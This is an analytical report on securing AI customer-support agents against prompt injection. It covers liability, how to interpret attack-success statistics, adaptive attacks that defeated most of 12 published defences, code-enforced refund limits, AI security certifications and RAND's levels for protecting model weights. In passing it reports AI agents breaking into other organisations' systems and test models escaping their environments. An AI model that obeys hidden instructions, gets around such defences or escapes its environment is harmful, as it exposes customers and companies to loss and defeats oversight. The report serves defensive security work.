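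Suppliers can also be sued. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against the company that supplied an employer's AI hiring software, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The applicant argued that the supplier had acted as the employer's agent in the legal sense. The ruling did not decide whether the supplier was liable.

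### Who pays in the end

Contracts can move a loss to a company that could have done little to prevent it. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider, which it doesn't name, updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If the developer behind the retailer's assistant used such a clause, the loss would fall on its customer, either the vendor or the cloud platform. A vendor that copied the clause into its own contracts would pass the loss on to the retailer, which can't see or change the refund tool's code. CoSAI's levels instead suggest that responsibility lies with the companies that build the agent.

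A bill in the US Senate would also put more responsibility on those companies. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The bill would expose businesses that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. It might not cover a wrongful refund, though, because the assistant has permission to use the refund tool.

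A clause between two companies doesn't normally stop outsiders from suing. A customer whose address leaked never signed the vendor's contract and could sue the retailer, the vendor or both. The Indian Express's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue* cites an expert who compares this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer. The retailer could likewise pursue the vendor, and the vendor the developer, as far as their contracts allow.

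Nobody would take legal action over one wrongful refund, because an hour of a lawyer's time could cost more than $200. The loss stays with the retailer unless the contract provides a cheaper remedy. The vendor could agree to credit the retailer automatically for any refund that exceeds the order's price or goes to someone who didn't place the order. The companies could confirm this from the logs without having to prove why the model followed the email.

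## How can a safeguard be judged without a configuration benchmark?

The retailer would rather know before an attack whether its safeguards work than argue about the refund afterwards. An administrator can tell whether a database is open to the internet by looking at one field. A vendor's claim that its filter stops prompt injection can't be checked that way, because a filter catches some malicious emails and misses others. A tester can only report a rate, such as three misses in 1,000 emails, and that rate applies only to emails like the ones in the test.

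### Which configuration benchmarks exist for AI

CIS, whose volunteers and vendors agree on settings for cloud accounts, doesn't appear to have published a configuration benchmark for any AI product. Its three companion guides extend the general CIS Controls to AI, and in July 2026 it added a spreadsheet for applying the same controls (CIS, 2026). None of these lists exact settings for a named product.

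The closest thing to a configuration benchmark for these safeguards is a set of operating systems for AI workloads that CIS (2026) released in April, already configured to match its existing benchmarks. An auditor can test them setting by setting. They are useful to whoever runs the servers, but a well-configured server can still run a model that obeys hidden instructions.

A benchmark could also cover the layers above the operating system. For the retailer's assistant, it could include yes-or-no checks of whether the vendor has fixed the model version, the software logs every tool request, data sharing with the developer is off, and the refund tool has an upper limit. CIS's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* already recommends version pinning, which means keeping the same model version until the customer chooses to change it. But such checks can't show how the model will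 behave, because its output also depends on the text it receives.

Some settings change how often attacks succeed, but not in a consistent direction. Cisco tested 15 models with attackers who kept trying over several messages. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, these attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, but 43.5% of the time when the model was set to reason through a problem before answering. That difference alone doesn't justify a benchmark that recommends reasoning mode for everyone.

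Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the company's tests of the model, complicates this advice. It reports that for an older model, Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the success rate of hidden instructions from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding tasks but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in a web browser. A benchmark would therefore need a separate recommendation for each model and use, and new measurements for every new model.

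### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester sends the assistant *n* malicious emails and none of them works. If each email independently has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on *p*, the tester sets this chance to the usual cut-off of 5% and solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a success, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at most about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a success.

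A 1% success rate is good for an attacker who can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. So even if the vendor truthfully reports 300 emails without a failure, an attacker who sends 100 could still have a better-than-even chance of getting through. If the true rate were 0.1%, the attacker would need 1,000 emails for the same chance, and sending that many is still easy.

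### When attempts are not independent

These calculations hold only if the attempts are independent. A test set may contain many versions of the same attack. Zorz (2026) raises this problem about large collections of attacks in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Suppose the vendor's 300 emails are 10 ideas, each worded 30 ways. If the wording makes no difference, the vendor has effectively run 10 trials, and the true rate could be as high as 26%.

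Successful attacks can also cluster in a few situations. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, and an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks. With reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%. All 15 were on the same task. If successes had been independent and equally likely on every task, the attacker would have broken about nine tasks at least once. A customer whose use resembled the vulnerable task would face a success rate of 7.5%.

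The same clustering probably explains why repeated attempts often succeed less than the formula predicts. The table compares predicted and actual success rates for three models. The figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* for the first model, VentureBeat for the second and Anthropic's system card for the third.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, as measured |
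|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption in the opposite direction. This attacker reads the assistant's reply, abandons what failed and builds on what nearly worked, so the hundredth email may be much more likely to succeed than the first. A test set written in advance doesn't contain emails written later to get around this particular filter, so the 3/*n* rule puts no limit on how often they will succeed, however many emails the vendor has tested.

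### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how much difference it makes when attackers adapt. They chose 12 recent defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers attacked them with automated methods that learn from each attempt, and also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

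Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The table gives the results for eight that deal with prompt injection.

| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks or repeats the trusted parts of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
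| Screens text with a separate model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs the task a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences in the first row and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Spotlighting is close to what the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines suggest for the AICM's control on prompt differentiation, so a vendor could follow those guidelines and gain little protection against a determined attacker. Microsoft also uses spotlighting, but only as one of several layers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

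The percentages come at the end of a long automated search, so they don't mean that 95 of every 100 malicious emails would get through. The defences faced different tests, so the table can't be used to rank them. The attackers also had advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack, such as seeing each filter's confidence score.

The competition partly addresses that last objection, because its participants had only limited feedback. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every scenario.

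Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. However, many of the successful attack texts didn't look harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block more legitimate messages. If the retailer receives 10,000 emails a month and a stricter filter wrongly blocks 2% of them, 200 customers get no answer. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can show a defence is broken but can't prove it is robust.

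### What developers reported in 2026

Developers' own tests have since become harder, and the results have improved. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues' work as a reason not to rely on fixed tests. Anthropic gave attackers many attempts at Opus 5 in three settings, and the table shows the share that succeeded with reasoning turned on.

| Setting | Attempts | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
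|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 on each of 40 tasks | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Graphical interface | 200 on each of 14 tasks | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Web browser | 10 in each of 129 environments | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |

The model improved greatly between the two versions, and in the browser the added safeguards mattered as much. They also cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. The coding figures may be too favourable because the attacker had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5.

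Zero successes in the browser are also weaker evidence than they seem. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.23%. But the ten attempts in each environment probably resemble each other, and counting only the 129 environments as independent raises the limit to 2.3%. Neither limit covers kinds of attack the testers didn't think of.

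The browser safeguards are a filter on incoming text and a second model that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic says an attack has to defeat both "independently". If each missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both if their misses were unrelated, but 10% would if they missed the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters, so a vendor that stacks two safeguards should measure them together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

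OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company, for attacks hidden in material that a model reads. An attacker with 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of at least one success against Astra. Anthropic reports 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI used a set of 1,810 attacks and tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and tested its own models without safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both reports, scored 27.0% in OpenAI's and 20.0% in Anthropic's.

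Neither company claims to have solved the problem. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection against AI browsers may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

### Limits outside the model

A filter that runs as a separate program can still have a failure rate, because it is usually another trained model making a judgment. David C recommends limits written in ordinary code, which avoid this problem as long as they rely on facts the model can't change.

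OpenAI tested a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. In deliberately difficult workplace tasks, the policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Those reductions are worthwhile, but some unauthorised transactions still went through because the policy relied on the model to follow it. A payment system that refused every transaction without the user's approval would have blocked them all.

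The retailer's assistant could have three limits of this kind.

| Limit enforced in code | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund cap of $200 each and $2,500 a day in total | Refunds never exceed $2,500 a day | Wrongful refunds within the cap | On a bad day, honest customers wait |
| Separate permissions: one account searches, another pays, and a search returns only the sender's orders | A stolen search key can't issue refunds, and a search can't return a stranger's orders | Someone forges a customer's address | Customers who write from a new address need an employee |
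| Human approval of refunds over $50 | No refund over $50 goes out until an employee confirms it | The employee approves a bad request | Staff time, and a slower refund |

If the retailer pays 1,000 refunds a month, averaging $40, it pays about $1,300 a day, so a daily cap of $2,500 would rarely block legitimate refunds. It would block some after a warehouse mistake that affected hundreds of parcels, and an attacker could use up the day's allowance to stop refunds to honest customers.

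The search limit works only if the code takes the sender's address from the mail system. If the model supplies the address in its search request, a hidden instruction can make it supply someone else's. The software must also start each conversation fresh, so that one customer's records aren't still in the prompt when the next email arrives.

If 200 of the 1,000 refunds are over $50, approving only those at two minutes each takes less than seven hours a month, compared with 33 hours for approving all 1,000. An attacker would probably then ask for $49, so the daily cap is needed as well. Employees who see 200 honest requests for every false one may also start approving requests without reading them.

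An auditor can test these limits much as CIS tests a cloud account. The auditor sends a $201 request directly to the refund tool, bypassing the model, and checks whether the tool rejects it. The vendor can write such tests without waiting for CIS, and about ten would cover the assistant's two tools.

But caps and permissions don't control what the assistant writes. It could still promise a customer a refund that the retailer's policy doesn't allow, much as Air Canada's chatbot did. Unless employees read every reply, the vendor has to accept that some replies will be wrong and measure how often.

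### Substitutes for a benchmark

A customer can get part of what a benchmark would provide from secure default settings, reference designs, tests repeated at each update and published failure rates. The evidence for these measures varies widely.

Secure defaults have the most direct support. OpenAI turns its confirmation policy on by default, and it tested the same models with and without the policy. Across all the kinds of harm it measured, the policy lowered the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, whose data leaks rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. So the value of a default depends on the model. A developer can also choose a poor default. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that reasoning was off by default in Grok 4.1 Fast, the riskier setting in Cisco's test, and that no benchmark or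 model documentation the researchers reviewed disclosed such a difference.

A reference design is a published plan for building a system safely. PYMNTS names one from Microsoft, called FIDES, which uses information flow control to prevent hidden instructions from steering an agent. In general, information flow control means that software labels each piece of data by its source, applies the same label to anything derived from it, and blocks sensitive actions that depend on untrusted data. The support for this is mainly the logical argument that if the labels and rules are correct, the block holds however persuasive the text is. But every refund that the retailer's assistant pays begins with a stranger's email, so a strict rule would block them all. The vendor would have to allow exceptions, such as letting the email supply an order number while the refund amount comes from the order records,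 and the guarantee would then depend on how safe those exceptions are.

CIS's article on its companion guides describes a sequence in which software cleans inputs, authorises tool requests, logs actions and reviews outputs. CIS says no single layer can provide end-to-end security. That is sensible, but the article doesn't report any tests of systems built this way.

There is good reason to repeat tests at each update, because new models sometimes do worse. On OpenAI's test of known attacks through connected services, the score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, according to VentureBeat, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI has since dropped the test because recent models score too high for it to be useful. It could still have been worth running to detect declines, since it had caught one only months earlier.

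Cisco suggests holding back a new model if the success rate of the most effective types of attack rises by more than three percentage points. The drop in OpenAI's score would have triggered this rule. A vendor's move from Claude Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 would not have, even though the rate in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards rose about fourfold, from 0.93% to 3.70%. For rates this low, a rule based on the ratio would be better, provided the test is large enough. If the old model failed on one of the vendor's 300 emails and the new one failed on four, the difference could easily be chance.

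Published failure rates are the easiest of the four to obtain, but also the easiest to misread. In Cisco's study, the models' ranking changed when attackers could continue over several messages. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed fairly often on single messages but had the lowest failure rate on longer attacks, at about 8%. Cisco sells AI security products. Its study tested users trying to persuade a model, which is different from hiding text in an email. The Gray Swan benchmark is closer to the retailer's case because it includes hidden instructions that lead to unwanted payments, but it doesn't include this vendor's prompts, filter or refund tool.

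Records of real attacks would be better evidence than any of these tests, but there are few, as the title of Coker's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) suggests. The vendor could publish its own attack success rate for the complete assistant, along with the number of distinct attacks, the attempts allowed on each, whether the attackers could adapt, and which safeguards were on. The retailer could then at least tell whether "no successful attacks" came from 10 trials or 3,000.

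## What does a security certificate for AI prove?

When a vendor publishes its own failure rate, customers have to trust the vendor's testing. A certificate from an outside auditor may reduce that reliance, depending on what the auditor examined. Companies that sell AI support software now display several certificates. Some auditors check how a company manages AI, some check which controls it has, and a few test how its product behaves under attack. A retailer that wants to know whether its assistant will follow instructions in a stranger's email needs the attack tests, which most certificates don't require.

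### The company, its controls and its product

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for managing AI. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews a company uses to control its work with AI. *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* (Colby, 2026), a comparison written by an auditor, counts 38 controls under nine themes in one of the standard's annexes. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that the auditor assesses the management system. The vendor could therefore earn a certificate for its careful procedure for approving new tools, even if that procedure had approved a refund tool that never checks who placed the order.

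The auditor first reads the company's documents and then checks whether the company follows them. According to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), a guide on a personal website, the certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns after about 12 and 24 months to check part of the system, and re-examines all of it before renewal. ISO (2025) published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, to make sure that auditors are competent to assess companies working with AI. It also covers how long an audit should take and how to suspend or withdraw a certificate, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

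The security company CrowdStrike holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for core parts of its Falcon platform, including its AI assistant, Charlotte AI. Express Computer's *CrowdStrike secures ISO 42001 certification* reports that the audit covered governance structures, policies, risk controls and development practices. It doesn't mention a test of how often Charlotte AI follows hidden instructions, and the standard sets no pass mark for such a test.

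An audit of controls is more specific. For a SOC 2 report, accountants test the controls that a company has chosen to include, often over several months. Germany's AIC4 works similarly for a single AI service in the cloud. The Federal Office for Information Security published it in 2021 as an AI companion to its C5 catalogue. An auditor could ask how the vendor restricts the assistant's search tool and check a sample of changes to those restrictions. Even with all the restrictions in place, the model could still promise a refund that the retailer's policy forbids.

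AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closest to testing the product. It was created by AIUC, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, reports that certification involves staged attacks on the agent every quarter and a yearly review of the company's operational, legal and technical controls. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) gave AIUC-1 four stars but is also a contributor to the standard, along with MITRE, Stanford, Google Cloud and Cisco.

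| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | Main evidence | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management of AI | A certification body | Documents, and signs that staff follow them | Every three years, with partial checks each year |
| SOC 2 | Controls that the company has chosen to include | Accountants | Tests and samples of those controls | Usually every year |
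| AIC4 | Controls on one AI cloud service | Accountants | Tests and samples of those controls | Usually every year |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent, and the controls around it | Outside assessors | Staged attacks, and a review of controls | Attacks every quarter, controls every year |

### From questionnaire to listing

The AICM, CSA's catalogue of AI controls, has its own assurance programme, STAR for AI, which opened in October 2025. The retailer's vendor would begin with the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire that turns the catalogue's 247 controls into 320 questions, by Colby's count. For each control, the vendor answers yes or no, describes what it has done, and states where its own responsibility ends and the customer's begins. The vendor reaches Level 1 by publishing its answers in CSA's registry, and nobody outside the company has to check them.

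Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allows a company to answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps, as long as the company documents each gap and sets a date for closing it. If the vendor screens emails but not gift messages for hidden instructions, it might reasonably answer "yes" to a question on checking inputs. A buyer who only counts the yeses would miss the gap, even though the vendor documented it.

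The vendor can then submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated service that uses a language model to grade every question and domain (Cloud Security Alliance, *Valid-AI-ted Overview*, 2025). A passing score earns a badge for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). The service costs $595 for up to ten attempts in a year and is free for CSA's corporate members (Cloud Security Alliance, *Submit to the STAR Registry*). When Cloud Security Alliance introduced the service for cloud providers, it explained that only the company that submits the answers receives the detailed scores.

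The service judges the vendor's written answers and can't test them, for example by logging in to the refund tool and requesting $201. This weakness is clearest for prompt differentiation, the AICM control on separating instructions from data, which no vendor can fully meet if David C is right. A vendor that answers "yes" and neatly describes its marker strings might score better than one that answers "no" and explains why. The scorer is also a language model reading text from an interested party. Prompt injection exploits this arrangement, although nobody seems to have reported an attempt.

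### How Level 2 changed

Level 2 is supposed to add an outside audit. In its first version, from 20 November 2025, a company qualified with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire that had passed the automated scoring. An auditor had therefore examined how the company managed AI, and a language model had graded the company's answers on the AICM, but no auditor had to check those answers against the company's systems.

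CSA was fairly open about this. It called the scheme an "initial version", and its registry page, *Listings for Zendesk*, called the certification "provisional". The first two holders, Microsoft and the support-software company Zendesk, were less careful. Zendesk's chief trust officer said in CSA's announcement that customers now had "independently validated assurance" of how the company managed AI. That was true of the management system but not of Zendesk's answers on individual controls.

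In March 2026 CSA published the rules for a fuller audit. Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) provides for an assessment against the AICM itself during an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 audit. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026), the auditors use a maturity model to score how well a company manages each area of control. Cloud Security Alliance's *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026) covers accountants who add the AICM to a SOC 2 report.

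A company can now reach Level 2 by extending ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both, or SOC 2 to include the AICM. Each route still requires a questionnaire that has passed the automated scoring, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. According to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can extend it to AI without also needing ISO/IEC 42001.

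Even specialists have had trouble keeping up with changes to Level 2. Colby wrote in August 2026 that it was available only to companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Catugal (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level*, reported another launch of Level 2 that November, a year after the first, and again described it as independent certification combined with automated analysis. Buyers therefore have to find out which version of Level 2 a vendor holds.

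The levels can mislead buyers, as two companies in the retailer's own market show. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Zendesk* shows that in August 2026 the company's Level 2 entry still consisted of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a scored questionnaire from November 2025. Its competitor Intercom had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a questionnaire from July 2026 and an AIUC-1 certificate, but no Level 2 entry, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Intercom, Inc*. The visible difference is that Zendesk's answers had passed the $595 scoring. A buyer who sorted by level would put Zendesk first, although Intercom had newer answers and only its listing showed any product testing.

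CSA doesn't appear to publish a count of its AI listings. The whole registry had more than 3,400 assessments in May 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026), but most were probably for ordinary cloud services. Level 2 for AI began slowly. Andesite (2026), a security company, announced in late January that it was the third holder in the world, and Theta Lake (2026), which sells compliance software, announced its certification in May. The registry's entry for Maven AGI, listed the same month, also includes the description of Level 2.

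### What a FedRAMP authorisation covers

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, authorises services, not models. Traditionally, a company selling an AI assistant to federal agencies has gone through the same process as one selling a database. In August 2025 FedRAMP gave priority to conversational AI services for federal employees under 20x, a newer process that replaces much written documentation with evidence that software can check. The rules have kept changing, so an agency should check which version a service has met. In June 2026 the assessment company Schellman described a restructuring of FedRAMP as the most significant since the programme began.

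Suppose the retailer's vendor wanted to sell its assistant to an agency. If the assistant ran on an authorised cloud platform, it could inherit the platform's physical security and much of its network security. It could also inherit controls on the service that runs the model, if the platform's authorisation includes that service. The vendor would still have to show how it limits its own staff's access, manages accounts and restricts the assistant's tools.

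Inheritance works for the locks on a data centre because they are equally strong whatever runs on the servers, but resistance to prompt injection depends on the application. The same model might safely summarise public documents for one application and leak personal records through another, because the applications have different prompts and tools. The cloud platform's assessor can't test a combination of model, prompts and tools that the vendor hasn't built yet. NIST's unfinished overlays for generative AI and agents might eventually specify what assessors should look for in the vendor's part.

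FedRAMP authorisations also differ in depth. StackPosture, a website that compiles vendors' certificates, lists Zendesk's authorisation in the lightest tier, which is for low-risk software. An agency that planned to let an assistant read sensitive records would need to check which tier the assistant's authorisation is in.

### How long does a certificate stay true?

A vendor that uses a model through a developer's API can usually choose between a dated version, which the developer promises not to change, and a general name that always points to the newest version. The dated version lets the vendor keep using the model that an assessor tested, but only until the developer retires it. In their 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and AWS promised at least six months' notice for models on Bedrock.

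Customers who use a finished product have less control over which model version they use. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT the same day and restored GPT-4o for paying users only after complaints. Companies that called GPT-4o through the API kept their access. The retailer is like the ChatGPT users because its vendor chooses the version.

Suppose assessors stage attacks on the assistant on 1 March, 1 June and 1 September, and the vendor's yearly ISO audit also falls on 1 March. On 10 April the developer gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the model, and the vendor switches to a new one on 9 June. The new model answers customers for 12 weeks before the next staged attack, and for almost nine months before the ISO auditor returns. The vendor would display the same certificates throughout. ISO/IEC 42006 provides for special audits outside the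 normal schedule, but a routine change of model probably wouldn't prompt one.

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might remain accurate during those months because it depends little on any particular model. A company with a good procedure for changing models still has one after it changes a model. A measured attack success rate is far more useful to the retailer, but it may be wrong the day after the switch.

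Questionnaire answers also go out of date. Zendesk renewed its answers on ordinary cloud security in June 2026, but in August its answers on AI were nine months old and followed an older edition of the questionnaire than Intercom's did. If Zendesk had adopted a new model in those nine months, a buyer couldn't have learned about it from the answers.

Continuous monitoring could fill some of these gaps. Cloud providers already scan for known software flaws and watch for changed settings, but an AI assistant would need additional checks.

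| What to measure | How often | What a bad result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, standing instructions, filters and list of tools | Continuously | The assistant differs from the one the assessor tested |
| Limits in code, such as the refund cap | Daily, with direct requests to the tools | A programming change has broken a limit |
| Success rate of attacks on the complete assistant | At every change in the first row, and regularly with new attacks | The model, prompt or filter has become weaker, or attackers have improved |
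| Wrongful refunds and replies that contain other customers' details | Continuously, from the logs | An attack or an ordinary mistake has got through |

Most of this testing is cheap. If each test email costs five cents in model use, sending 3,000 of them after a change costs $150. The expensive part is finding people who can invent attacks the vendor hasn't already tested, which is why a yearly or quarterly visit from outsiders would still be worthwhile. The vendor could publish the date of its last test and the model version next to its certificate, so that a buyer could see whether they still matched the certificate.

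CSA is working on something closer to this for the most serious risks. Security Boulevard describes a planned annex to STAR for AI that covers matters such as limits on an agent's autonomy and the loss of human oversight. A later phase is meant to test whether those controls hold against jailbreaks and failed attempts to undo an agent's actions. CSA plans to finish by the end of 2027.

### Do audits reward paperwork?

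Critics of certification argue that auditors check documents because documents are easy to check, and that they have little reason to be strict with the companies that pay them. Parts of STAR for AI support both complaints. A vendor can resubmit its questionnaire until the wording passes, and customers don't see the failed attempts. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) writes the catalogue, runs the scoring and collects a fee for each certificate, from €600 for the smallest companies to €12,000 for those with more than 1,500 staff in scope, on top of the auditor's charges. Its *Code of Practice for Assessment Firms Offering STAR* (2025) is a guide for firms that want to "effectively upsell STAR services to clients".

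None of this shows that the auditors are dishonest. Companies also pay for their financial audits, and those are useful. Rules on how long an AI audit should take make it harder for a certification body to win clients by offering a very short one. But an auditor who follows every rule can still certify a well-documented company with a poorly designed refund tool, so stricter auditors would solve only part of the problem.

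The best argument for the programme is the public questionnaire, which is useful even without an audit. As with cloud services, a vendor answers once for all its customers, including small ones that might never get a reply to their own questions. A buyer can download several vendors' answers to the same questionnaire and compare them line by line. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluate the Security of Your Cloud Service Provider* (2024) notes that a customer can also ask an unlisted provider to complete one.

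Public answers are also harder to change quietly. Suppose the vendor writes that its search tool returns only the sender's orders, and a leak later shows that it returned everyone's. The retailer could point to a dated statement, which would be especially useful if the contract had made the answers binding. The questionnaire also covers where the customer's responsibility begins, so the retailer can learn before signing which duties the vendor expects it to perform.

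Buyers can compare only the companies that choose to publish their answers in the registry, and Security Boulevard complained that companies selling security products for AI agents were missing from it. Even so, 320 specific answers, some of them flattering, are more useful to a buyer than a badge that reduces them to pass or fail.

### What the retailer could conclude from a certificate

Suppose the vendor shows the retailer a STAR for AI Level 2 listing based on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a scored questionnaire. The retailer could conclude that an outside auditor found a working system for managing AI, and that the vendor answered CSA's questions clearly enough to pass. If an auditor had also assessed the vendor under the March 2026 rules, the retailer could also conclude that someone outside the company had looked at the AICM controls themselves.

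Before relying on any of this, the retailer should check the certificate's scope. According to StackPosture, Zendesk's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is limited to four product areas, including its automation features and its workforce management software. A vendor's certificate would be of little use to a retailer that bought a product outside its scope, even though the registry lists the vendor.

The retailer couldn't conclude that the refund tool checks who placed an order, that the assistant still uses the model it had at the time of the audit, or that hidden instructions rarely work. It also couldn't assume that the model's developer had passed a similar audit. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* includes an ISO/IEC 42001 entry for that developer, but the retailer would have to look for one for whichever developer its vendor uses.

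The retailer would learn more from an AIUC-1 certificate, because outsiders would have attacked the agent within about the past three months. However, Intercom's registry entry gives only the certificate's date, not the number of attacks or the failure rate. The retailer would have to ask the vendor for the latest test report and check that it covered an assistant that used the same model and had permission to pay refunds. It should also ask for the private Valid-AI-ted report, which the vendor already has and which would show the lowest-scoring answers.

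## What must the developer of a frontier model secure?

Nobody can revoke a stolen copy of a developer's model weights, whereas a vendor can cancel its stolen access key within minutes. The AICM has controls on protecting weights, and NIST plans an overlay for developers, but catalogues written mainly for ordinary products don't specify how much protection is enough when the attacker may be a foreign intelligence agency. This gap matters most for frontier models, the most capable of their time.

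*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), explains that weights are an attractive target because a thief who has them can avoid the cost of training and use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and computers to run it, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

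Developers also have to protect other people from the model. In 2026, several models under test got out of their test environments and into outside companies' systems. RAND's work covers only weight theft, so it helps with this problem only where the same safeguards apply to both.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting old software to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts estimated how feasible each attack was for each of five classes of attacker. RAND generally assigned each safeguard to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it stops, then adjusted the assignments after further consultation. Each level includes all the safeguards from lower levels.

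| Level | Attackers it should stop | Controls that mark the step |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, least privilege, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
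| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption during processing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Reaching SL3 is difficult because an insider already has a valid account. At SL3, employees can work with the weights only through software that lets them run or adjust the model without copying them. RAND also wants fewer people to have access. Some of its experts insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

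At SL4, RAND assumes that the attacker knows of software flaws nobody else has found, so it no longer relies on software alone for the most important safeguards. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them over a 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. If a hardware device limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the copy would take 23 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. Some of the experts thought this control extremely useful, but others thought it would achieve little and get in the way of legitimate work.

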